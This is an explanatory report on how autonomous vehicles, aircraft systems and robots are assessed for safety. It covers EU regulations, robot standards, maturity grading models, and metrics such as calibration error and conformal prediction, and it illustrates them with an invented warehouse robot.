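The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets binding rules for approving fully automated vehicles that serve a predefined area or route, or park themselves. It defines unreasonable risk as an increase over the risk of manually driven vehicles in comparable services and situations. Because the comparison is with existing traffic, this standard may be easier to meet than one based on careful drivers alone.

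A footnote in the regulation offers "an indicative aggregated acceptance criteria of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation", based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Manufacturers could consider this figure when introducing comparable services, but they may use other metrics and methods if they can demonstrate an absence of unreasonable risk. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), guidance from the Commission's research centre, stresses that the figure is only an example and that the regulation sets no specific criterion or metric.

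The rate corresponds to one death in ten million hours. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each running ten hours a day, would reach that total in just under three years. Because the rate is per hour, the distance allowed per death depends on speed. A shuttle averaging 15 km/h would be allowed one death per 150 million kilometres, and a motorway lorry averaging 90 km/h one per 900 million. Ciuffo and colleagues mention deaths per kilometre and per trip as alternatives, and recommend deriving a threshold from the particular use and operational design domain. The invented warehouse company's criterion is stricter, because it allows one serious injury, rather than one death, per ten million robot-hours.

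An overall rate is not enough for approval. The manufacturer must also show, for each safety-relevant scenario, that the system does not increase risk compared with manual driving. This requirement can reveal poor performance that an average hides. For example, a shuttle that was excellent in traffic but poor at noticing cyclists at dusk could meet an overall target and still fail this requirement, but only if the scenarios included cyclists at dusk.

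Some of the scenarios have fixed parameters. If another road user cuts in front of the vehicle, it must avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact exceeds

v / (2β) + ρ + τ/2,

where v is the closing speed, β the braking deceleration, ρ the delay before braking starts and τ the time it takes to build up to full braking. The regulation assumes 6 m/s², 0.1 s and 0.3 s for most vehicles, which gives 1.41 s at a closing speed of 50 km/h. If passengers may be standing, hard braking could throw them to the floor. When another vehicle cuts in, the assumed deceleration therefore falls to 2.4 m/s² and the threshold rises to 3.05 s, so a shuttle with standing passengers is excused some collisions with vehicles that an ordinary automated car would have to avoid. For pedestrians and cyclists the assumed deceleration stays at 6 m/s². The requirement applies only if the other road user was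 visible for at least 0.72 s before cutting in.

The formula expresses a stopping distance as a time. For the invented warehouse robot, which has a reaction time of 0.2 s and brakes fully at once, it gives 2 / (2 × 2.5) + 0.2 = 0.6 s. Multiplied by the robot's speed of 2 m/s, this is the same 1.2 m as before.

At up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must not hit an unobstructed pedestrian crossing at walking pace, and if the pedestrian was hidden from view, it must reduce its impact speed by at least 20 km/h. A manufacturer may depart from the listed parameters if it documents its own metrics and assumptions and supports them with monitoring data.

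A national type-approval authority, or a technical service acting for it, reads the documentation, makes spot checks, and can test any performance requirement. It also audits the safety management system, whose certificate is valid for at most three years. The manufacturer keeps the most detailed hazard analysis but must open it for inspection. Approval means the remaining risk is considered acceptable for putting the vehicle into service, but the manufacturer remains responsible for safety throughout the system's life.

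*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March without changing the fatality footnote. It prepared the way for unlimited sales of cars that park themselves, which had been capped at 1,500 registrations per type per year. The new annex is more prescriptive than the rest. Self-parking cars may drive no faster than 30 km/h and must avoid colliding with anyone or anything in their path. Testers place an object at several specified points, such as behind a curve or at the bottom of a ramp, and check that the car stops.

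Much still depends on the manufacturer and the authority. The manufacturer specifies the size of the test object, which represents the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect. The basic test will therefore not reveal that a system cannot detect a crawling toddler. The authority can add tests and sets the pass and fail criteria itself, and the 2022 regulation calls for special attention to children and prams. A diligent examiner should therefore catch the problem, although two examiners might settle on different criteria.

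### Aircraft

Aviation has stayed closer to its established approach of requiring stronger evidence where a failure would be more severe. In 2021 the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE published AIR6988, a gap analysis that identifies where existing aviation standards do not fit machine learning but sets no requirements.

The same committees are drafting a standard to fill the gaps, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, with a target date of 31 December 2026. It describes a development process for learned components, from requirements and data through training to installation on the aircraft's hardware. The aircraft's safety assessment would still set the required reliability. Once the standard is published, an applicant would still need its aviation authority to accept it as a means of compliance.

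EASA has issued its own guidance in a concept paper (second edition, 2024). It covers systems that assist people (Level 1) or work in a team with them (Level 2), and leaves more autonomous ones for later. The central requirement is "learning assurance", which means that the applicant must define the conditions in which the learned component will operate, show that the training and test data represent them, and demonstrate that performance carries over to data the network has not seen. The applicant must also check that the version installed on the aircraft behaves like the trained one.

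The concept paper sets no general accuracy figure, and applicants agree the details with EASA case by case. In late 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that would formally add this approach to its rules.

If EASA's guidance applied to the warehouse robot, its makers would have to justify their collection of images as carefully as other engineers justify source code. For instance, they would have to show that kneeling workers, dark overalls and dim aisles appear often enough in the data. This responds to the traceability problem by letting an assessor ask why the developers chose these images, even when the assessor can't tell what a particular weight does.

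### Robots

Standards for robots retain more fixed numbers. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, has one part on industrial robots and another on their installation in workplaces. It sets reliability requirements for safety functions and limits how hard a robot may press against a person. Those limits come from an earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066, which allows a sustained force of up to 140 newtons on the hand and 65 on the face. An inspector can check compliance with a force gauge, and two inspectors should get similar results.

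ISO 13482 covers personal-care robots, including mobile servants, wearable devices that assist movement and machines that carry people. The 2014 edition sets performance levels for safety functions according to the type of robot, and ISO's revision extends the scope to service robots more generally. ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless industrial trucks, is a closer fit for the invented warehouse robot than either version of ISO 13482. It requires performance level d, the company's target level, for the function that detects people in the vehicle's path.

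Two-legged robots are harder to fit into this scheme, because they fall over if an emergency stop cuts power to their motors. ISO began work in 2025 on ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots that must actively keep their balance. It is still in development, so manufacturers of humanoid robots cannot yet cite a finished standard that defines a safe stop for these machines.

These standards mostly leave manufacturers and installers to judge their own work. But from 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will require an independent organisation, called a notified body, to assess safety components and embedded systems that perform safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Manufacturers will need this assessment even if they follow a harmonised standard. The regulation sets no maximum failure rate for these components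 and systems.

It is open to dispute whether "self-evolving" covers the warehouse robot's detector, which performs a safety function and gets its behaviour from training but does not change between updates. If the term means that a system keeps learning in use, the manufacturer could assess the detector without a notified body. If it includes any behaviour that emerged from training, a notified body has to be involved. The broader reading makes more sense for safety, because a frozen network can fail to detect kneeling workers just as one that is still learning can.

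### What tests, proofs and grades count for in law

These standards and regulations give the most legal weight to measurements. A manufacturer seeking EU approval for an automated vehicle must submit its validation results with their uncertainty, and later report how the vehicle performs in service. Simulation results count only if the manufacturer shows that they match physical tests, and simulation cannot replace the physical tests that the regulation specifies.

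The EU regulation's examples of suitable safety analysis include fault trees and failure mode and effects analysis, a systematic review of how each part might fail, but not formal proof. A manufacturer could still submit a proof in support of its argument, and the authority would decide how much weight to give it. In aviation, by contrast, the DO-333 supplement specifies which verification objectives a formal analysis can satisfy.

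Maturity grades have no status of their own in any of these documents. The nearest equivalent is the certificate for a safety management system, which is also a judgement about people's work but has no levels.

### The move from fixed tests to argued cases

The main argument for safety cases is that nobody can write a complete list of tests for an open environment. A parking shuttle and a motorway lorry need different evidence, and rules written for today's sensors may not suit future ones well. Fixed tests also encourage manufacturers to optimise for them. This is a particular danger with learned components, because developers could train a network on the same scenarios that examiners use. A safety case requires the manufacturer to explain why its evidence covers the conditions its vehicle will meet. UN work on the rules has supporters in both industry and government.

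Flexibility also gives manufacturers and authorities wide discretion. The manufacturer chooses the metric, the threshold, the comparison with human drivers and most of the scenarios. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and Consumer Reports worries that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". It wants independent assessment by NHTSA or outside experts. Countries with type approval require a review by law, but the reviewer relies on documents the manufacturer wrote and may have far fewer specialists than the manufacturer.

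Safety cases are also harder to compare than test results. A buyer can rank vehicles by their stopping distances in a fixed braking test, but two approved safety cases may use different units and reference drivers and rely on confidential analyses. Countries could also undermine the goal of harmonisation if they follow China in adding detailed provisions of their own. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international motoring federation, describes the rules as the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

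In October 2026 the Netherlands presented UN experts with the idea of an AI management system, which would regulate how companies handle data, train models and control changes. Companies would not have to put individual products through AI tests or have model updates approved again. This would save authorities a lot of work, but the evidence would concern the company's processes more than the machine itself. A well-run company can still release a bad update, and without a new approval nobody outside the company would have to check it.

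The EU's combination of fixed scenarios and a safety case seems a better compromise. The scenarios set a common minimum, manufacturers can depart from them if they justify it, and the safety case covers whatever the scenarios omit. However, the fixed scenarios are few and cover situations that experts already understand.

Data from vehicles in service could make comparison easier, but only if manufacturers report how far their vehicles have driven as well as how often they crash. Consumer Reports asks for both figures, along with whether the vehicle had left its operational design domain and whether someone was assisting it remotely. Because crashes are rare, regulators are also looking for earlier warning signs. In October 2026 the European Commission presented tests of such indicators on driving data containing 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is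 perfect, following distance scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. The Commission plans to repeat the analysis on more datasets and on data collected in the field.

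## Grading a system with a maturity model

Maturity grades have no legal weight under the rules for autonomous machines, but a manufacturer can still use one to tell customers how thoroughly its product has been assessed. Since 2025, researchers in the United States and China have proposed three grading schemes for AI systems, two of them for machines that act in the physical world.

The designers of a maturity model choose several dimensions, such as testing and security, and define ordered levels for each, with criteria and required evidence. They also have to decide how to combine the grades. If a warehouse robot reaches level 4 for testing but only level 1 for security, the assessor could report both grades, average them or report only the lower one, and each choice would give customers a quite different impression.

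### The Capability Maturity Model

The idea of a maturity model comes from quality management. Philip Crosby's 1979 book *Quality Is Free* described five stages in how companies adopt quality practices. Ron Radice and his colleagues at IBM, working under Watts Humphrey, adapted the stages to software, and in 1986 Humphrey took the idea to the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. The institute developed the Capability Maturity Model (CMM) because the US government wanted a way to assess its software contractors.

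*Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1993) defines five levels. At level 1 (Initial), success depends on individual effort. At level 2 (Repeatable), organisations manage projects well enough to repeat earlier successes. At level 3 (Defined), all their projects follow versions of one documented process. At level 4 (Managed), they measure the quality of their process and products, and at level 5 (Optimizing), they use those measurements to keep improving.

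Each level above the first has several "key process areas", 18 in all, and each area has goals. To reach a level, an organisation must meet every goal at that level and at the levels below it. A company with excellent quality measurements, a level 4 practice, would therefore stay at level 1 if it did not control changes to its requirements. Paulk and colleagues admit that levels 4 and 5 were "relatively unknown territory" for the software industry. They defined these levels by analogy with other industries and from the few software examples they could find.

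The CMM grades an organisation, whereas the newer schemes grade a system for a particular use. A level 5 company can still build a bad robot, so its grade is useful as evidence only if level 5 companies build bad robots less often than companies with lower grades.

### Whether higher levels meant fewer defects

Most of the studies found fewer defects at higher maturity levels, though the evidence that maturity was the cause is weaker. *How Software Process Improvement Helped Motorola* (Diaz and Sligo, 1997) compared 34 projects in the company's government electronics division. It counted defects that went undetected until after the development phase in which they arose. Projects at level 2 had 890 such defects per million lines of assembly-equivalent code, and those at levels 3, 4 and 5 had 411, 205 and 126.

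That is a sevenfold difference between levels 2 and 5. But the projects graded themselves, many were unfinished, and Motorola was running other quality programmes at the same time. Diaz and Sligo, who worked for Motorola, acknowledge that maturity does not explain all the improvement.

Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000), in *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort*, studied 30 products from one IT company and also found that higher maturity went with higher quality. They reported that a more mature process took more effort in itself, but that the savings from better quality outweighed the extra effort.

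A count of defects gives a misspelt label the same weight as a system crash. In *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?*, Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter (2011) analysed the severity of 7,545 defects from one company, which rose from level 1 to level 5 over twenty years while building an inventory system of 7.7 million lines of code. They estimate that the share of severe defects among those found in development fell from 66% at level 1 to 45% at level 5 for complex projects, but only from 61% to 60% for simple ones.

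The share of severe defects found in development fell from 64% to 47% where requirements were clear, but changed little where they were ambiguous. Clarity made no significant difference to the defects that users found after release. If the pattern for development carries over to robots, a mature process should help the braking controller more than the person detector, because nobody can completely specify what a person looks like.

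The main contrary result comes from a centre that built software for NASA's flight missions. *Measuring the Impacts Individual Process Maturity Attributes Have on Software Products* (McGarry, Burke and Decker, 1998) examined more than 90 projects and found no significant correlation between maturity and defect rates among those with detailed maturity data. Defect rates had improved steadily over 14 years, independently of the centre's CMM activities.

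This is a problem for any study of a company that matured over time, because its tools and staff probably improved as well. Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter offer a partial answer, because the company they studied slipped from level 3 to level 2 in the thirteenth year before recovering. They report that severe defects were more common when the level was lower. A single slip is weak evidence, but it is better than a trend that only goes in one direction.

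Maturity may also make results more consistent. Agrawal and Chari analysed 37 level 5 projects from four organisations and found that high maturity weakened the effects of most factors that researchers had thought influenced effort, quality and development time. However, all the projects were at level 5, so the data don't allow a comparison with less mature projects.

### A grid for embodied AI

Darling and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories want to extend maturity grading to embodied AI. They start from seven characteristics that the US standards agency NIST associates with trustworthy AI, roughly reliability, safety, security, accountability, explainability, privacy and fairness. They pair each one with six stages of a system's life, from requirements and data collection through training and testing to deployment and monitoring. An assessor would grade each of the 42 combinations,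 such as privacy at the deployment stage.

So far they have sketched levels only for robustness, which is not a separate item on the NIST list. The right-hand column below applies their levels to the invented warehouse robot.

| Robustness level | Evidence required | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ad-hoc testing | A few scenarios and informal claims | Engineers step in front of the robot a few times |
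| 2. Structured testing | Documented scenarios that cover the identified operating conditions | Tests for each listed floor, load and lighting condition |
| 3. Measurement-driven | Systematic tests, with measurements guiding the choice of scenarios, and quantified performance bounds | Extra tests where the detector was least certain, and an upper limit on its miss rate |
| 4. Statistical guarantees | Formal statistical guarantees across the operating domain, and monitoring in operation | A guaranteed limit on detection errors, and a robot that slows down when uncertainty rises |
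| 5. Formal verification | Proofs about components that together guarantee properties of the whole system, and a monitor with formally verified responses | A proof that covers detection and braking together |

Darling and colleagues insist that each level specify what evidence shows it has been achieved. They illustrate this with uncertainty estimates from a drone-detection system. Some characteristics conflict. For example, protecting privacy can make a system harder to explain. Darling and colleagues propose using mathematical optimisation to make such trade-offs explicit. However, they sketch only one scale and give no rule for combining results into an overall grade, so their proposal is closer to a research plan than to a method ready for assessors to use.

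### Grading how well performance is known

*The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) sets out its criteria in much more detail. The model is meant to help users trust an AI system as much as it deserves and no more. An expert first identifies the user and the task, then grades the system on five dimensions: performance characterisation, bias and robustness, transparency, safety and security, and usability. Each dimension has four levels, which roughly mean not addressed, basic, systematic and comprehensive. A system must meet all the criteria for a level to reach it, and the expert reports the five grades without combining them.

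Performance characterisation measures how well people know the system's performance. At level 1 nobody knows it, and at level 2 somebody has measured it on a similar task. Level 3 requires systematic evaluation on the actual task and at least one estimate of uncertainty. For level 4, developers must know performance in every relevant respect and measure how well people do their jobs with the system. A detector that misses half the people it should detect could get a high grade if its developers had measured this carefully.

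Steinmetz and colleagues gave level 3 for performance to a version of PhaseNet, a neural network that finds the arrival of earthquake waves in data from ground sensors. It received that level because researchers had tested it on the right data and found that it detects about 80% of arrivals, give or take five percentage points. ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, received only level 2 for answering questions about nuclear science. It had done well on general science tests, but nobody had evaluated it systematically on nuclear questions.

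PhaseNet also shows how strict the "all criteria" rule is. Researchers had identified and measured some of its biases, but it stayed at level 1 for the combined dimension because they had not measured its robustness.

### Levels for a bounded claim

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes six levels, T0 to T5. A robot's level applies to a specific configuration, task, environment and degree of supervision, so the same robot can have several levels at once.

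| Level | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| T0 | No claim, only prototypes or selected demonstrations |
| T1 (constrained) | Mostly predefined behaviour, within independent physical limits and under continuous human supervision |
| T2 (partial) | Selected skills, with monitoring and a person ready to take over |
| T3 (conditional) | A complete task in validated conditions, where the system detects when it can no longer continue safely |
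| T4 (high) | Several tasks or combinations of skills, including foreseeable failures handled without immediate human help |
| T5 (sustained) | A claim that people keep valid while tasks, models and conditions change |

Assessors consider capability, safety and residual risk, system assurance, evidence, and governance during deployment. The overall level cannot exceed the level of the least well supported safety-critical dimension, so excellent task performance cannot make up for uncontrolled physical risk. An assessor can also lower the level if evidence expires, monitoring stops working, an incident remains unresolved or the system changes. This is a clear improvement on a certificate that stays in place after the product has changed.

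The survey describes the levels as an analytical tool, not a certification scheme. It leaves numerical thresholds, acceptable risk and the required evidence to standards for each domain. As an example of T3, it gives a warehouse robot that picks and places specified objects in validated workspaces.

The levels mix the strength of the evidence with the breadth of what the system does. According to the survey, a narrow industrial system could support a T4 claim in a tightly constrained domain. But the definition of T4 refers to multiple tasks or combinations of skills, so a robot with overwhelming evidence for a single simple task might not get past T3.

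### Two grades for the warehouse robot

Suppose the invented company runs its detector on 2 million recorded encounters with people, and it misses 20. The miss rate is 1 per 100,000 encounters, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 1.5 per 100,000. At that rate, the robot fails dangerously 100 times as often as the company's target allows. Even at the low end of the interval, it fails 60 times as often as allowed.

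Under the Trust Calibration Maturity Model, an assessor might give these grades:

| Dimension | Invented evidence | Level (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Performance characterisation | Systematic test on the actual task, with a confidence interval | 3 |
| Bias and robustness | Main biases identified, misses compared for standing and crouching people, one test in dim light | 2 |
| Transparency | Workers roughly understand when the robot stops, and engineers have examined a few misses | 2 |
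| Safety and security | Basic guardrails against misuse, and a supplier secures the software in ways customers cannot check | 2 |
| Usability | Basic controls and a manual | 2 |

The robot gets its highest grade for performance, although it is far too dangerous by the company's own standard. The safety grade does not show this danger either. Steinmetz and colleagues define safety as preventing harm from the system, but their criteria for the levels concern misuse, attacks and confidential data, so an assessor could grade the robot's safety without asking whether it stops for people.

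Under the T0–T5 scheme, the assessor must compare the remaining risk with an acceptable limit. If that limit is the company's target, the robot fails on a safety-critical dimension. On a strict reading, its claim for unsupervised work around people is then at T0. The company might still reach T1 for a different claim, such as one for movement along fixed routes behind barriers under continuous supervision.

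Suppose the company adds a conventional laser scanner that stops the robot for any object in range, and the rate of dangerous failures drops below the target. After the company repeats its tests, the performance grade is still 3 because the quality of the company's knowledge has not changed. But the T-level could rise to T3 if the company also validated the complete task and the robot could detect when conditions had changed too much to continue.

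Neither scheme is wrong here, but a customer could easily misread "level 3 of 4 for performance". Steinmetz and colleagues suggest presenting the grades alongside information about performance, which seems essential for a machine that can injure people. The customer should look at the miss rate first.

### Why levels cannot be averaged

Paulk and colleagues describe the five levels of the CMM as an "ordinal scale", which means that the numbers only give the order of the levels. An average also depends on the distances between them. If robot A has level 3 on both of two dimensions, and robot B has level 1 on one and level 4 on the other, A has the higher average, 3 to 2.5. But the designers could have numbered the top level 10 instead of 4 without changing the order. B would then have the higher average, 5.5 to 3, although neither robot is any different.

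People still average maturity levels, which assumes that the steps between levels are equal. In their study of severe defects, Harter and colleagues score a project as 2.5 if it spent half its time at level 2 and half at level 3. Motorola's projects scored each activity from 1 to 10, averaged the scores for each process area and counted 7 or more as a strength. Averaging may do little harm when a researcher is only looking for a trend, but Motorola's results suggest that the steps were unequal. Defects per million lines fell by 479 between levels 2 and 3, but by only 79 between levels 4 and 5.

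The T0–T5 scheme sets the overall level by the weakest dimension, which avoids averaging. Assessors must still compare levels across dimensions, and it is hard to say whether "systematic" evidence about security is worth as much as "systematic" evidence about braking. Darling and colleagues list this as an open question. The rule also discards information, since a robot with one weak dimension gets the same overall level as a robot that is equally weak on all five. Reporting the full set of grades, as Steinmetz and colleagues do, preserves more information but is less convenient.

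### Box-ticking

Once a level helps a company win contracts, its managers have a reason to pursue it for its own sake. In *A Mature View of the CMM*, Curtis, who helped write the CMM, recalls executives in the early 1990s saying "Level 5 by 1995!" and later settling for level 2 or 3. Under such pressure, he writes, both the improvement team and the organisation want a better rating more than they want to find problems, and the assessment "reverts to an audit and the answers are canned".

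Curtis blames how organisations used the model. He argues that they can show progress in individual process areas without reaching the next level, and that the Software Engineering Institute trained its evaluators to compare contractors' strengths and weaknesses instead of scoring levels. His reply is sensible, and it also suggests that the single number most people will remember is the least useful product of an assessment.

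Darling and colleagues also worry about "checkbox compliance". They criticise existing models that rely on yes-or-no indicators and document review, and want numerical measurements with clear thresholds. That should make empty claims harder, but a company could still reach a threshold by choosing easy scenarios. If the warehouse company tested its detector only on people standing upright in good light, an excellent score would be weak evidence of safety.

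Steinmetz and colleagues accept that broad criteria are somewhat subjective. They present their model as a way to structure discussions between developers and users, and say it has been very useful for this. They also describe level 4 as an aspiration for most systems and consider lower levels the right target in many cases. A maturity model is easy to defend as a checklist of missing evidence. The warehouse company, for instance, could see from its low grade for bias and robustness that it needs to do more tests in dim aisles.

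### Whether proof belongs at the top

Darling and colleagues rank formal verification above statistical guarantees in their sketch. That ranking makes sense if the proof covers the whole system, as their level 5 requires. But without an exact specification of a person, the warehouse company can realistically prove only that the braking controller works once the detector has reported someone.

The record of 20 misses in 2 million encounters is far more informative about the robot's main danger than that narrow proof, but an assessor might be tempted to give the proof a high grade because it is mathematical. The company could have the proof and know nothing about the misses. This would be less of a problem if level 5 also required all the evidence for level 4, but the sketch does not include that condition. Darling and colleagues do not specify what combination of testing, verification and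 monitoring should be enough for each level.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* distinguishes formal, statistical, empirical and operational evidence without ranking them, since each has its own weakness. Controlled tests, for instance, cover only the scenarios someone chose. Deployment records are realistic, but a clean record may just mean that the robot was seldom near people or that nobody reported the near misses. The survey recommends connecting these sources through explicit claims and assumptions instead of adding them into one score. This seems better, because which evidence is most valuable depends on what could go wrong with the particular machine.

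### No level has a harm rate

None of the three schemes ties a level to a rate of injuries or dangerous failures. Darling and colleagues want numerical thresholds but have not set any for harm, and Steinmetz and colleagues leave the acceptable level of performance to the user and the task. The T0–T5 scheme requires acceptable risk but leaves the figure to standards for each domain. Those standards would need to be written before two assessors could be expected to agree. A customer therefore cannot convert "T3" into a number of dangerous failures per hour, the way an engineer can convert an integrity level using its hardware target.

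The studies of the CMM come closest, but they measured software defects. At Motorola's rates, a braking program equivalent to 20,000 lines of assembly code would have about 18 defects that got past the development phase in which they were introduced at level 2, and two or three at level 5. Testers would catch some of them before release. Of the rest, one might only corrupt a log file, while another might delay the brakes and could injure someone. If the detector misses a kneeling worker while its code runs as written, a count of software defects might not include that failure.

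To estimate a harm rate for each level, researchers would need to follow many systems at that level and record their hours of operation and the injuries they caused. They would also have to compare machines doing similar work, since a T3 robot in a crowded warehouse could injure more people than a T1 robot behind a fence.

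## Measuring trustworthiness and turning it into a score

A maturity grade reflects how thoroughly people have assessed a machine, so a customer who wants to know how well it works needs measurements. For a learned component, engineers measure how often it is wrong and whether it gives warning when it is likely to be wrong. Some organisations combine these measurements with judgements about matters such as privacy and publish the result as a rating.

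### From a property to a decision

Engineers begin with a property, such as "the robot notices people in its path", and choose a metric for it. For the invented warehouse robot, a sensible metric is the share of encounters in which the detector misses the person. Misses per image would be easier to count but less useful, because the robot takes many images as it approaches someone and can miss the person in a few but still detect them in others.

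The next step is to set a threshold. Once hardware failures are accounted for, the company's target allows about one missed encounter in 50 million. Someone must also decide what happens when a measurement crosses the threshold. Darling and colleagues want every measurement to trigger a specific response, such as alerting an operator or switching to a cautious fallback. For example, a poor miss rate in testing could block a release, while low confidence during operation could make the robot slow down.

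Detectors have a threshold of their own. They attach a confidence value to each object they report, and the robot ignores anything below a chosen value. Lowering that value reduces misses but causes more false alarms. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, turn the choice into a price, λ, which is the number of false alarms a user would accept to avoid one miss. If a detection has probability p of being real, keeping it costs 1 − p false alarms on average, and dropping it costs λp. It is therefore worth keeping whenever

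p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ).

If the warehouse company would accept 99 needless stops to avoid missing one person, the robot should stop for anything with at least a 1% chance of being a person. This rule depends on estimating that probability accurately, which is hard in bad weather. In fog, Taylor and colleagues found that 17% of the detections with estimated probabilities near a 9.1% cut-off were real, so their rule would have discarded some that it should have kept.

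### Calibration

A detector is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors working outside their training conditions, gives the example of predictions with a score of 0.8 that are correct about 80% of the time. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) applies the same idea to robots that follow spoken or written instructions, which should complete the task in 80% of the attempts where they report 80% confidence.

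The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). Engineers sort detections into bins by confidence and find the gap in each bin between the mean confidence and the share that were correct. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more detections:

ECE = Σ (detections in bin / all detections) × |share correct − mean confidence|

Here is an invented set of 1,000 detections by the warehouse robot.

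| Confidence | Detections | Mean confidence | Share correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 100 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 200 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 500 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | | | | **0.057** |

The detector's confidence is off by about six percentage points on average, in this case always too high. Engineers could easily lower this error without improving the detector. If they also counted 9,000 detections with 1% confidence, of which 1% were correct, the calibration error would fall to 0.0057.

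More seriously for safety, calibration error only covers objects the detector reported. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime driving scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The smallest detector, YOLOv8n, had a calibration error of 0.016 in clear weather and 0.014 at night. Its detections were still correct about as often as its confidence implied, but the share of people it found fell from 45% to 25%. The clear and night images came from different collections, so darkness may not explain the whole drop. Calibration can also get worse, as it did for another detector, DETR, whose error rose from 0.44 in clear weather to 0.58 at night.

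Confidence can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless as a warning. If a detector reports 90% confidence every time and is right 90% of the time, its calibration error is zero, but the confidence scores don't show which detections are wrong. *CalVLA* (2026) distinguishes calibration from the ability to tell successes from failures, and notes that a robot can keep issuing confident actions after it has failed to grasp an object.

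### Disagreement between networks

Another way to estimate uncertainty is to train several networks for the same job, known as an ensemble, and compare their outputs. Suppose five versions of the warehouse detector process the same shape in an aisle. If their confidence that it is a person ranges from 0.88 to 0.91, the outputs agree closely. If the values are 0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.6, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.3, so the robot should probably be careful. Running all the networks takes time, which can be a problem for a machine that must react within a fraction of a second.

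Darling and colleagues are studying image-based systems that detect incoming drones, mainly using ensembles. Such a system must recognise many types of aircraft against forests, cities and deserts in all kinds of light. A missed drone can be a security threat, but frequent false alarms lead operators to ignore the system. Because real images are expensive to collect, the team generates synthetic ones, controlling details such as the type of drone, the terrain, the weather and the presence of birds. They find images where uncertainty is high, generate more like them, retrain the networks and measure the uncertainty again.

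Darling and colleagues report a preliminary finding that the model is less likely to be correct when its uncertainty is high. This is encouraging, but it does not show how many errors a given uncertainty threshold would catch. They have not yet determined which features of an image cause the uncertainty, or at what level the system should raise an alert or refuse to decide. They also ask how to convert "high uncertainty in forested terrain at dusk" into a robustness score.

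The networks in an ensemble can all make the same mistake if they learn from the same data. For example, if none of the training images showed a kneeling worker, five networks could all miss one and agree that the aisle is empty.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Engineers can also check whether an input resembles the training data. One method uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them. It reconstructs unfamiliar scenes badly, so a large reconstruction error is a warning that the input differs from the training data. Another method uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features are from the training data's average, relative to how much those features normally vary, individually and together.

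In *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a network to estimate, from a single camera image, the probability that a small self-driving car called a DonkeyCar would still be safe a short time later. Their method adjusted the network's confidence when the inputs looked unusual. They tested it in darkness and with blurred images, biased steering and delayed processing, none of which had been part of the network's training. The average calibration error was 0.116, or nearly 12 percentage points, which is 37% lower than the 0.184 of the best existing method they tried.

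Mao and colleagues included a separate score for faults in the car's movement, since a camera image can look normal while the steering is faulty. The score added little to the calibration, because a car with faulty steering soon drifted to places where the view was unfamiliar, which raised the reconstruction error. A warehouse robot with faulty steering, however, could hit someone before its view looks unfamiliar.

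A warning about unfamiliar input also does not always coincide with a mistake. A new poster on the warehouse wall could trigger a warning although the detector still finds everyone, while a worker crouching among boxes might look so much like the boxes in the training data that the detector misses the worker and no warning appears.

### Conformal prediction

None of these methods comes with a guarantee. Conformal prediction does, and it works with any detector, including a bad one. Suppose the warehouse company records 999 encounters with people, and engineers apply the method as follows:

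1. For each encounter, they find the highest confidence the detector gave the person before the robot came within its stopping distance of 1.2 m. They subtract this from 1. A high score therefore means that the detector nearly overlooked the person.
2. They choose an acceptable error rate α, here 1%.
3. They sort the n = 999 scores from lowest to highest and select the one at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounding up if necessary. Here the rank is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990.
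4. They use that score as the limit. If the 990th score is 0.40, the robot stops whenever the detector is at least 60% confident that it sees a person.

The next encounter will then be within the limit with a probability of at least 99%. If nothing distinguishes it from the 999 recorded encounters, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 among all the scores, and 990 of those ranks are within the limit.

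This proof works only if the scores are exchangeable. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines scores as exchangeable if reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Encounters recorded in July and an encounter in a dim aisle in December are probably not exchangeable.

The 99% is also an average over all the sets of 999 encounters that the company might have recorded. For about one set in twenty, the true miss rate would be roughly 1.6% or more, rather than 1%. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* uses a stricter version of the guarantee that also limits this risk, but this version requires the scores to be independent as well as identically distributed.

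The guarantee also does not apply separately to each kind of person. If one encounter in a hundred involves a kneeling worker, the robot could miss every kneeling worker and still achieve 99% coverage.
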